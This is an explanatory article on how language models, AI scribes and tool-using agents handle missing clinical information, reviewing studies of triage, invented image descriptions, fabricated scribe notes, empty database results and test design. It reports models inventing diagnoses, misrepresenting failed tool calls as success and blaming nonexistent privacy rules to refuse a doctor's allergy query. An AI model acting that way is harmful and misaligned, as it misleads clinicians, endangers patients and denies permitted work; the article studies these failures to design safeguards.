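One of the most alarming figures is based on very few patients. According to the abstract, incomplete transcripts led both models to discourage 100% of lumbar punctures in cases of subarachnoid haemorrhage, but that figure applies only to histories with 40% of the features or fewer. Across all histories, GPT-5.2 advised against the procedure in 12.5% of the cases that needed it and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. Those percentages are consistent with two and three patients out of 16, so the 100% figure probably covers no more than two people. The triage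 results are more reliable, since they are consistent with 18 and 23 unsafe recommendations among 42 emergencies.

The experiment also differs from the woman's chat. The models read finished transcripts and could not ask the patient anything. The triage question had four options, from the emergency department to self-management, with no "cannot decide" option. Every transcript ended with a statement that the patient's neurological examination was normal, which is a reason to worry less. The study therefore shows that the advice became more dangerous as details went missing, but not whether the models would have asked for those details in a conversation.

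### Is training to blame?

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the problem to training. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text with probable words, and later tuning teaches it to give answers that people find helpful. They argue that neither stage teaches it to look for what the text leaves out or to treat a missed bleed as far worse than a needless scan. Auger and Scott suggest a similar cause, but neither paper tests its explanation.

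A model could wrongly advise the woman to book a routine appointment for at least three reasons. It might read silence as a denial and put her risk at 0.11%. It might disregard the missing question and treat her as an average headache patient, with a risk of 1%. Or it might correctly estimate 0.58% but treat anything below 2% as routine. Only the first error comes from reading missing information as normal.

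A direct test would use two versions of one transcript. In one, the doctor never asks whether the onset was sudden, and in the other she asks and the patient says no. If the model gives a bleed the same probability in both, it is treating an unasked question as a denial. Auger and Scott asked the models to estimate the likelihood of each diagnosis, but they compared long histories with short ones rather than unasked questions with denials.

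Training has not made models completely insensitive to missing information. GPT-5.2 declined to make a decision more than twice as often when it had a fifth of the history as when it had all of it. Some models in the ClosureBench tests even requested more information when they already had enough. Instructions also affect how models handle gaps. *Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History* describes software that checks a history for completeness and has a language model generate follow-up questions until there is enough detail.

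Models may also have learned that a gap in a real medical record can be mildly reassuring. This is usually true, because doctors often skip a question or a test, such as lactate, when they see no need for it. In Auger and Scott's transcripts, the gaps came from random sampling and weren't reassuring, but nothing available to the models indicated this. If this learned pattern is the cause, the models gave the missing information too much weight, not too little.

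*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a medical exam question lacks the information needed to answer it. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, almost none did, and the models answered with full confidence. The paper appeared in January 2025, so the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. An exam question also calls for an answer in a way that a patient's story does not.

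*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5, on 1,373 of the same benchmark's questions. It argues that one score should not cover several skills, such as noticing that the correct answer is not among the options, recognizing that the answer is unknown, and being less confident when wrong. A model could be good at one and poor at another.

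### Omissions in the advice

Sivanathan and colleagues also cite an early version of the NOHARM benchmark study, in which 76.6% of errors were omissions. In the current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), omissions account for more than 80% of severe errors. The benchmark has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four clinical tools that search medical literature. Their main results cover 20 recent models and the four tools.

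An omission in NOHARM is an action that the model should have recommended but didn't, such as ordering a critical test. The gap is in the model's output, not its input, and Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to the cases so that models would have enough to work with. Their automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it.

NOHARM is therefore evidence that models give incomplete advice, which could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. But the benchmark is little evidence of how a model interprets a patient's silence, because a model could ask every relevant question and still fail to recommend a follow-up visit.

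### What users leave out

A model cannot weigh a symptom that nobody tells it about, so some failures may begin with the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They had to name the relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine.

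When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In chats with participants, they named one in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model. Participants named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chat, and by at least another 34 between the chat and the final answer.

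More than half of the loss therefore came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition, and symptoms that patients left out explain little of that part. The models made it hard for participants to pick the right condition, because they suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat and only 34% of them were correct. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users.

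Missing symptoms help explain the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with a gallstone scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants were working from a written description, so real patients may leave out different things.

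Two participants described the same bleed to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

This case resembles that of the woman with the suitcase in that the two chats differ by one unmentioned detail. But GPT-4o already had enough information to make a dark room bad advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also be a sign of meningitis, which needs urgent treatment. We also can't tell from two chats whether the missing detail caused the difference, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions.

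Sivanathan and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that the models had the knowledge to ask but not the objective. Bean and colleagues describe users supplying too little information and models failing to get their correct suggestions across. Both groups agree that a chatbot that takes a doctor's place needs a doctor's skill at interviewing patients, because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

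### The cost of sending everyone to hospital

A chatbot could avoid missing bleeds by sending everyone with a headache to hospital. In the hypothetical group, that would mean sending all 1,892 people who didn't mention a sudden onset to catch 11 bleeds, or 171 needless visits per bleed. Among people who were asked about a sudden onset and said no, the same policy would lead to 891 needless visits per bleed.

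Whether a hospital visit is worth it depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with a needless visit. Someone who considers a missed bleed 500 times as bad should send in the patient who said nothing about onset, but not the one who denied a sudden onset. A model that treats silence as a denial will give the first patient the wrong advice, even if it gives a missed bleed that same weight.

Asking is much better than either policy. Of the 1,892 silent people, 108 would say yes if asked about a sudden onset, and 9 of those have a bleed. Sending only these 108 to hospital would catch 9 of the 11 bleeds, with 11 needless visits for each bleed caught. Real conversations need more than one question, and Sivanathan and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether asking helps. Extra questions lowered accuracy in the MediQ study, while a structured interview raised it in the SymptomAI study.

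Sivanathan and colleagues acknowledge that excessive caution also causes problems, including crowded emergency departments and chains of unnecessary tests. They think a system that refers everyone still fails to distinguish between patients. In Auger and Scott's study, GPT-5.2 recommended an MRI scan for 20% of younger patients with typical migraine, who usually don't need one, but failed to recommend one for 18.8% of patients with a brain tumour. Lowering its threshold for recommending scans to everyone would reduce the number of missed tumours but lead to even more unnecessary scans.

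Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbots made people overcautious. Participants in all four groups, including those without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care.

### How a scribe fills in the silence

Clinicians increasingly use AI scribes, programs that turn the conversation in a consultation into a draft note for the clinician to sign. A scribe can omit a symptom that the patient mentioned, or record an answer to a question that nobody asked.

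In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, US clinic visits and scenarios the researchers wrote. None came from live use of the products. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. An error counted if both upheld it, or if only one did and a third model also upheld it.

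By this standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12 others. But the overall rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is about what counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure flagged 27.8%, while a model with more lenient instructions flagged 96.5%. The individual errors are more informative than the rate because they show how a scribe can turn one kind of evidence into another.

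| In the consultation | In the scribe's note |
|---|---|
| A telephone call, so no examination | Examination findings, as if the clinician had observed them |
| The patient reports inflamed knees, and the clinician finds swelling and redness | The patient denies swelling and redness |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An allergy to aspirin |
| The clinician asks about allergies and the patient answers | Nothing about allergies, although the note lists a prescription |

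Two of the three products documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribe had reworded the patient's own account as a clinician's observation. A patient's account of a rash is much weaker evidence than an examination, and someone reading the note could not tell that the description came from the patient.

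Fox and colleagues found this error in ten consultations. They did not calculate a rate because their collection does not reliably label which consultations were remote. They also identified a group of errors that includes recording negative answers to questions nobody asked. For example, a scribe writes the equivalent of "denies sudden onset" when the subject never came up.

The invented aspirin allergy could be dangerous because the patient had chest pain, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. A scribe that fills a gap with a specific answer can therefore do harm even if the answer is not reassuring. Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record to consult, so a scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid some of these inventions, particularly the names and dates.

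Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The difference may be largely due to the method. The strict reviewers confirmed 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of proposed omissions, because whether a fact belongs in a note is often a matter of judgment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, found that automated checkers also tend to miss omissions.

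### What the next reader inherits

Suppose the woman with the headache tells her doctor by telephone that the pain peaked within seconds. With the invented numbers above, her risk of a bleed is 8.3% (18 in 216). The scribe leaves the onset out of its note, and the doctor signs without noticing. A nurse or triage model working only from the note would put her risk at 0.35%, the same as for any other note that doesn't mention the onset. If the scribe instead writes "denies sudden onset", the estimate falls to 0.11%.

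The false denial is also worse because it is harder to catch. An experienced nurse may notice that the note doesn't mention the onset and call the patient, but she has little reason to repeat a question that the note shows as answered. A program that extracts symptoms from notes would store the denial as a true negative, and any model trained or run on those data would inherit the error. Nobody could find it without the recording, the transcript or the patient.

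An invented examination can mislead a model in the same way. Every transcript in Auger and Scott's study ended with a normal neurological examination, which was true of the simulated patient. If a scribe added the same line after a telephone call, the triage model would receive the same reassuring finding even though nobody had examined the patient.

The clinician who signs the note is supposed to catch such errors, but Fox and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. A doctor who has just finished the call will probably remember that she didn't examine the patient. She may find it harder to notice a missing answer or recall whether she asked about the onset. A scribe could write "not asked" or "not examined (telephone call)" so that the next reader knows the question is still open. FHIR already has codes for both.

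## Missing images and empty tool results

Unlike an AI scribe, which has a recording of the consultation, a model asked to interpret a chest X-ray may receive only the question, because the upload failed or another program passed on the text without the image. A language model agent that looks up a patient's allergies may receive an empty list, either because the patient has none or because the query went wrong.

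Without the X-ray, the model may invent a finding. With the empty list, the agent may read the blank as normal and report that the patient has no allergies. The only good response to a missing X-ray is to point out that it is missing. An empty list is harder to handle, because "no allergies" is sometimes the right answer.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any image. The questions covered 20 categories, from radiology to number plates. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a "mirage" if it described an image without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image.

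The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

When Asadi and colleagues gave the models the common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence, the problem got worse, and most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface that developers use, but this advantage seemed to disappear when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital software might well add such a line automatically, even if the image then fails to load.

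### Invented diseases and invented good health

Models sometimes treat a missing image as a normal one and describe healthy lungs or harmless moles. When asked about abnormal findings on a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with no image attached. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but overall it invented a disease more often, including melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

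In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested whether the invented diagnosis depends on who the patient is. He sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole. None included an image. Some began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", with the age, sex and race varied.

*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), a summary from Vohra's university, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in an average of 18% of cases and refused in the other 82%. The detailed results imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in just under half of its answers, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in fewer than 1%. GPT-5.4 therefore produced roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

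The table shows GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for four of the twelve patients, with its share of 100 answers.

| Patient | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Benign mole, 47% |
| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Multiple sclerosis, 32% | Benign mole, 50% |
| White man, 65 | Chronic lung disease, 41% | Glioma (a brain tumour), 63% | Melanoma, 40% |
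| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Meningioma (a brain tumour), 61% | Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), 47% |

The invented findings lean towards disease. A model defaults to whatever the prompt makes likely, which is not always good health. A request to diagnose a brain scan makes a tumour or multiple sclerosis likely, while a young person's question about a mole makes a harmless mole likely. A false diagnosis of melanoma causes alarm, and a false "benign" may delay treatment.

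Claude refused all 100 requests about a mole when the prompt did not describe the patient. When one sentence described the patient as a 65-year-old white man, Claude diagnosed melanoma 94 times, compared with 5 times for a white woman of the same age.

Melanoma is more common in older white people, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans. Vohra points out that his experiment cannot show whether the models learned these real differences or a bias in their training data. But real differences in risk cannot explain a rate of 94%. Sapio cites a cancer centre's estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 moles become melanoma, so a harmless mole would be a much better guess even for an older white man.

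### An honest explanation beside a false diagnosis

Vohra's prompts required the models to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. The models could leave the diagnosis field null. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field.

A doctor who read the whole answer might realize that the diagnosis was worthless, but software that copied only the diagnosis field into the patient's record would store a diagnosis of melanoma. Checking the image field would not catch the error, because Claude marked the image as present in all 100 answers about this patient, including the six in which it gave no diagnosis.

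Small changes in wording also mattered. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 requests about the 65-year-old white man, so a test that used only "lesion" would have missed Claude's problem. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which diagnosed seborrheic keratosis in an older woman 62% of the time with "mole" and 65% with "lesion".

Every prompt in this study falsely stated that one image was attached. The 18% is therefore more relevant to automated systems, in which one program tells the model that an image is attached and another fails to deliver it, than to people who forget to attach a picture. It does not estimate how often those people get an invented diagnosis. Automated systems can avoid most of the risk without a better model by using ordinary software to check that the image file exists before sending the question.

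### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding, three of them medical. On average, the four models they tested kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

Part of that is luck. One of the medical tests has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that gets 80% of them right with images would keep 62.5% of its score by tossing a coin. But luck does not explain everything. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 62% with them, while random guessing would give 20%.

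The instructions for the multiple-choice tests required the models to select an answer, so these scores do not show that the models believed they had an image. They are evidence that the questions contain many clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

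GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt acknowledged that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On a test that covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23, higher in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses more of the hidden clues when it acts as if it had an image, and answers more conservatively when it is told to guess. That is plausible, but they made this comparison with only one model. The instruction also asked for a reason, so mentioning the missing image was not the only change to the prompt.

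One proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models can answer without seeing the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full test to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The 15.4% figure is misleading on its own. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions, so the method deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps questions on which a model's usual guess is wrong, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from chance.

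In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from clues in the text without using visual information, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two open models to detect answers that seemed not to depend on the image. Across all the tests, one standard classifier judged individual answers correctly 72% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, where chance is 50%. A classifier that compared matched pairs of answers was right 92% of the time for the smaller model and 77% for the larger one.

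Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is consistent with two causes but does not establish them. They also had to infer which answers ignored the image, by checking whether the model gave nearly the same answer without it. If they are right about the causes, removing clues from the questions would fix only the first.

### What OpenAI reports about missing inputs

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two tests of this kind. In one, OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts. In the other, an agent had to answer questions with web browsing tools that did not work. OpenAI counted how often the answers were deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

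| Test | o3 (older model) | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart image | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and broken tools and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. The improvement is large, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks. On a broader collection of unanswerable questions, the rate of correctly declining to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

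The 9% is also far below the rates that Asadi and colleagues found for models including GPT-5. The two groups used different images, prompts and definitions of failure, so their figures do not contradict each other. But GPT-5.4, a later model, still invented diagnoses in about half of its answers to Vohra's prompts. Good results on missing charts evidently do not guarantee good results on missing scans, at least when the prompt states that a scan is attached.

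With GPT-5.4, OpenAI also checked for the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 card, using prompts chosen to represent real use. These tests can show how often users encounter such behaviours, but a failure that is rare in ordinary chats could still be common in a hospital system that often loses images. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking questions when missing information could change the outcome, but this description is not a measured rate.

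### An empty allergy list

Suppose an agent is helping a doctor prescribe an antibiotic. It queries the hospital's database for the patient's allergies and receives `[]`, an empty list. The list could be empty for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different action.

| What the empty list means | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The list is complete and has no entries | Report that no allergy is on record, and suggest asking the patient |
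| The query had the wrong patient or a filter that excluded the allergy | Check the patient's identity and search again without the filter |
| The agent has no permission to see allergies | Report this and ask someone who has access |
| The database took too long, and the software turned the error into an empty list | Try again a limited number of times, then report the failure |
| Something cut off the output before the first entry | Request the missing part |

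Even a complete allergy list with no entries does not prove that the patient has no allergies. Many hospitals record "no known allergies" as its own entry, which a nurse adds after asking, so an empty list may mean that nobody asked.

An agent that reads every empty list as "no allergies" will usually be right, which makes the error easy to miss. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an allergy on record, and 5% of queries fail at random and return an empty list, the agent receives 905 empty lists, 5 of them for patients with a recorded allergy. It would be right about the record for 99.4% of those lists and could still recommend a dangerous drug to five patients.

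Nothing in the 905 lists shows which five are wrong. If the database reported its failures, the agent would have 50 failed queries to repeat, including the five that produced the wrong lists. The agent only needs a response that distinguishes a failure from an empty record to find them, not better judgement.

### Services that return nothing when they misunderstand

Commercial services often return an empty list for a query they could not interpret. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a service that searches for people by job. A search for the rank "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" found none, and the service reported success both times.

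One study tested 27 companies' services with slightly wrong queries, such as a synonym or a number in the wrong format. When a service published its allowed values in a form that software could check, a wrong value produced an error message in all 111 cases. When a service gave them only in a written description, 44 of 61 wrong queries failed without warning.

Li and colleagues then gave 12 language models ordinary tasks that used these services. One field accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name the field didn't accept. When the researchers put the accepted names in the machine-readable list, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts.

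In 94 runs, the last search returned nothing. The models told the user that there were no matching people in 41% of these runs, and in 28% they did so without any caution. In another 12%, they invented a number. The models retried with a different value in only 11 runs, and none of those found anybody. For example, one model tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's name for the department was "it".

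An agent that checks allergies could make the same mistake if it searches for "penicillin" in a database that files the allergy under "beta-lactam antibiotics". Li and colleagues recommend repeating an empty search without the filter. If the full list has entries, the filter may have been the problem, and the agent must then read those entries to answer the original question. One model in the study removed its filter and received 42.6 million records.

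A service can also ignore a filter it cannot parse. When Li and colleagues wrote a range of company sizes as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Such a result gives a careful user less reason for suspicion than an empty list does.

Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the other services, so they have an interest in showing that such platforms are useful. That interest does less to explain the models' behaviour, and they released a record of every query so that others can check the results.

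### What agents do with failed results

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested four older models on tool results that were empty, null, garbled or cut short, but all marked as successful. The models treated 56.6% of these results as real data, for example by reporting that there were no transactions, and acknowledged a technical problem in 43.2%.

Some of those failures are debatable. A working database returns an empty list marked as successful when there are no transactions. Singh counted "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication, but counted a similar answer as honest when it began by saying that the model could not retrieve the profile. The model had no way to determine whether the data didn't exist or the retrieval had failed. The safest answer would have been that the query returned no records and that this might reflect a fault.

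When told to prioritize privacy and security, the models blamed a nonexistent privacy rule in 3.95% of answers, up from 0.25%. One of these answers refused a request for a patient's allergy history, and a doctor who read it might look for someone with permission instead of reporting a broken database. The result comes from GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, so newer models may behave differently.

An explicit error message makes fabrication much less likely. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions that only a tool could answer, then made every tool fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a false value or a false excuse. It gave one or the other 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but the value was replaced with "REDACTED", and 8.1% of the time when the result was empty.

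The 8.1% is much lower than Singh's figure, partly because the questions were different. Sethi and colleagues asked for exact values, such as an account balance, and an empty result does not suggest any particular balance. When the question is whether there are any transactions or allergies, "none" is an obvious answer, so the 8.1% may underestimate the risk for the doctor's agent.

Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9% by adding an instruction to the prompt that the model write a line labeling the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Prompts that told the model to check the result but didn't provide these labels worked less well. However, every tool in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A hospital would also need to know how often the model rejects a good result.

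### Missing evidence and false evidence

A tool can also return an allergy list that includes latex but omits penicillin. Because the list looks normal, the gap is harder to notice than an empty result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared explicit errors with results that looked plausible but were wrong, including lists with an item removed. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message, 58.8% of cases with a plausible but wrong result, and 26.8% of cases in which the tool had worked.

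Asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result did not help. They noticed 60.6% of the plausible errors without the instruction and 59.6% with it. An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), had more success with brief warnings about a broken calculator, but its models had to judge only one result at a time. Kraishan suggests that a general reminder may be less effective when a model is also carrying out a longer plan.

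*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether agents recover from bad evidence. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required several facts. In each run, they replaced one important tool result with a missing, irrelevant or false one, then let the agent continue with working tools. They made 3,175 altered runs with three models.

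In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the correct answer, and in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually not false evidence that was fluently written. So a blank result may be less dangerous than a convincing false one if the agent can look elsewhere. These agents could search again for the same facts, but a patient's allergy may be recorded in only one place.

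An agent can also fail before any result arrives. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool. The tools returned values chosen to differ from what a model was likely to remember. The best model, Grok 4.3, used the tool and its result correctly in 86.3% of tasks. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common failure was not making a valid tool call.

In the allergy example, the agent would then advise the doctor without having checked the record. Improving the database's responses cannot prevent this, but the hospital's software can reject a prescription unless the agent's log contains a successful query. Soni did not test empty results, so the 86.3% does not measure how the models would interpret one.

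Models that did call the tool sometimes ignored what it returned, especially on familiar subjects. A typical model did this in 12.2% of finance tasks but only 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, according to Soni's poster. Finance tasks involved quantities such as share prices, for which a model can easily make up a plausible number.

### A response format for empty results

A database can give the agent most of what it needs to interpret an empty list. For the patient with no recorded allergies, the response could look like this:

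```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "patient_id": "48213",
  "patients_matched": 1,
  "searched": "hospital allergy list",
  "not_searched": "family doctor's records, scanned letters",
  "filter": "none",
  "complete": true,
  "total_entries": 0,
  "last_reviewed": "never",
  "entries": []
}
```

The status shows that the query worked. If the query had timed out, the status would be "timeout" and the response would omit the list of entries, so that no program could count an empty list and get zero. "Never" is a better value than null for the last review, because null could mean either that no review has happened or that its date is missing.

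Returning the number of matching patients helps prevent mix-ups. If the agent searches by name and the database returns only the first match, the agent can't tell from the result whether another patient has the same name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) makes this point about lookups in general. With a total count or a full list, the agent can tell whether to continue or ask which patient the doctor means.

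The total number of entries also shows when a list has been cut short. If the total is 2 but the response contains only latex, one allergy is missing. This works only if the database counts the entries before anything can cut the list short.

Whether "no" would be over-closure depends on the result's coverage, which is described by the fields for what the database searched and whether the list is complete. Here, the agent can say that the hospital's list has no entries, but not that the patient has no allergies, because the database did not search the family doctor's records and nobody has reviewed the list. *GroundEval* (2026) tests agents on a similar principle. An agent gets full credit for answering that something did not happen only if it searched the places where a record of it would be.

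*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes rules for what an agent may do next. It distinguishes between a found value, a successful search with no match, a failed search and an out-of-date result. Under these rules, software must never turn a failed search or a search with no match into "zero" or "false" by default. Designers must decide for each source whether finding no match counts as a reliable "no".

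Such a format is limited by what the tool can detect. A database can detect that a query timed out, but Chandradevan and colleagues point out that a search tool cannot detect its own failure, so a warning has to rest on a prediction that the results are poor. That prediction can be wrong, and an agent that trusts a false warning will ignore useful evidence.

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents often kept using a broken search tool after dismissing its results. After judging five results in a row useless, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. Forcing a guess would be wrong for an allergy check, but having the agent message the doctor after two or three failed attempts would avoid both endless searching and a false "none".

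The agent can still omit an allergy from its summary after the database has returned it. Hoang, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, studied a travel agent program that rewrote lists of flights for its users. The program corrupted 11% to 13% of the values and dropped rows from some of the longest lists without warning. Sending the original data directly to the user's screen avoided these errors. A hospital could do the same by displaying the original allergy list and its status next to the agent's summary, so the doctor does not have to rely on the agent's wording.

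## How tests of AI models reveal or hide these errors

A test can include cases with misread blanks and still hide the errors in its overall score. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 cases, and in 20 of them (2%) the right answer depends on noticing that a value is missing. Model A gets 95% of the ordinary cases right but only 20% of those 20, because it usually reads a blank as normal. Model B is just as good on the ordinary cases and gets 80% of the 20 right. Their overall scores are:

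A = 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%

B = 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 80% = 94.7%

Model A misreads 16 blanks and the other model misreads 4, yet Model A's score is only 1.2 points lower. If two equally good models were each tested on a different random sample of 1,000 cases, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

The ranking can even put a worse model above a better one. Model C also gets 80% of the blank cases right but only 93% of the ordinary ones, so it scores 92.7% and ranks below A. Compared with A, it makes 12 fewer mistakes on blank cases and about 20 more on ordinary ones. If a mistake on a blank case does twice as much harm as one on an ordinary case, C is the better choice.

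Scoring the cases with missing information separately would show whether a model misreads them as normal, but only if the test's designers know which cases those are. Some measures leave these cases out. The standard score for pose models, for example, excludes absent joints.

### Cases with nothing missing

On a test without any blank cases, A and B would both score 95%. Such tests are common. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of diagnosis give the model the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one tidy summary. They warn that this can overstate a model's competence by hiding a tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early.

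Whoever wrote the case description already knew the diagnosis and included the facts that lead to it. The model never has to notice that nobody asked about the onset of a headache, because the description includes it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 language models on 29 standardized cases. Every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list most when much of the information is still missing. The result is only indirect evidence that models mishandle missing information, because a whole list is also harder to get right than a single diagnosis.

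### One patient in four versions

A more direct test is to give the model several versions of one case that differ only in the value being tested. The case could be the woman with diabetes from the foot clinic. In every version, she has a numb right foot with a good pulse, and her record has only two entries about her left leg, one for the pulse in the foot and one for any past surgery. The model has to report what is known about the left pulse and choose her risk category.

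Under the foot guidelines, lost sensation alone puts her in category 1, lost sensation with arterial disease in category 2, and lost sensation with an amputation in category 3.

| Version | Left pulse field | Past surgery | Correct report on the pulse | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Present | None | Normal | 1 |
| Abnormal | Absent | None | Absent, so check the arteries | 2 |
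| Unmeasured | Blank | None | Not checked, so ask the nurse to feel for it | 1 or 2, depending on the pulse |
| Inapplicable | Blank | Left leg amputated below the knee | No left foot to check | 3 |

Each version differs from the next by a single entry, so if the model gets only one version wrong, the designers know which entry it mishandled. The unmeasured and inapplicable versions have the same blank and differ only in the surgery entry.

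The test needs both questions because, in the last version, a model could notice the amputation, correctly choose category 3 and still describe the left pulse as normal.

Always answering "unknown" has to fail too, but counting the four versions separately gives that strategy some credit, as the table shows.

| Strategy | Normal | Abnormal | Unmeasured | Inapplicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every blank as normal | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
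| Always answer "unknown" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
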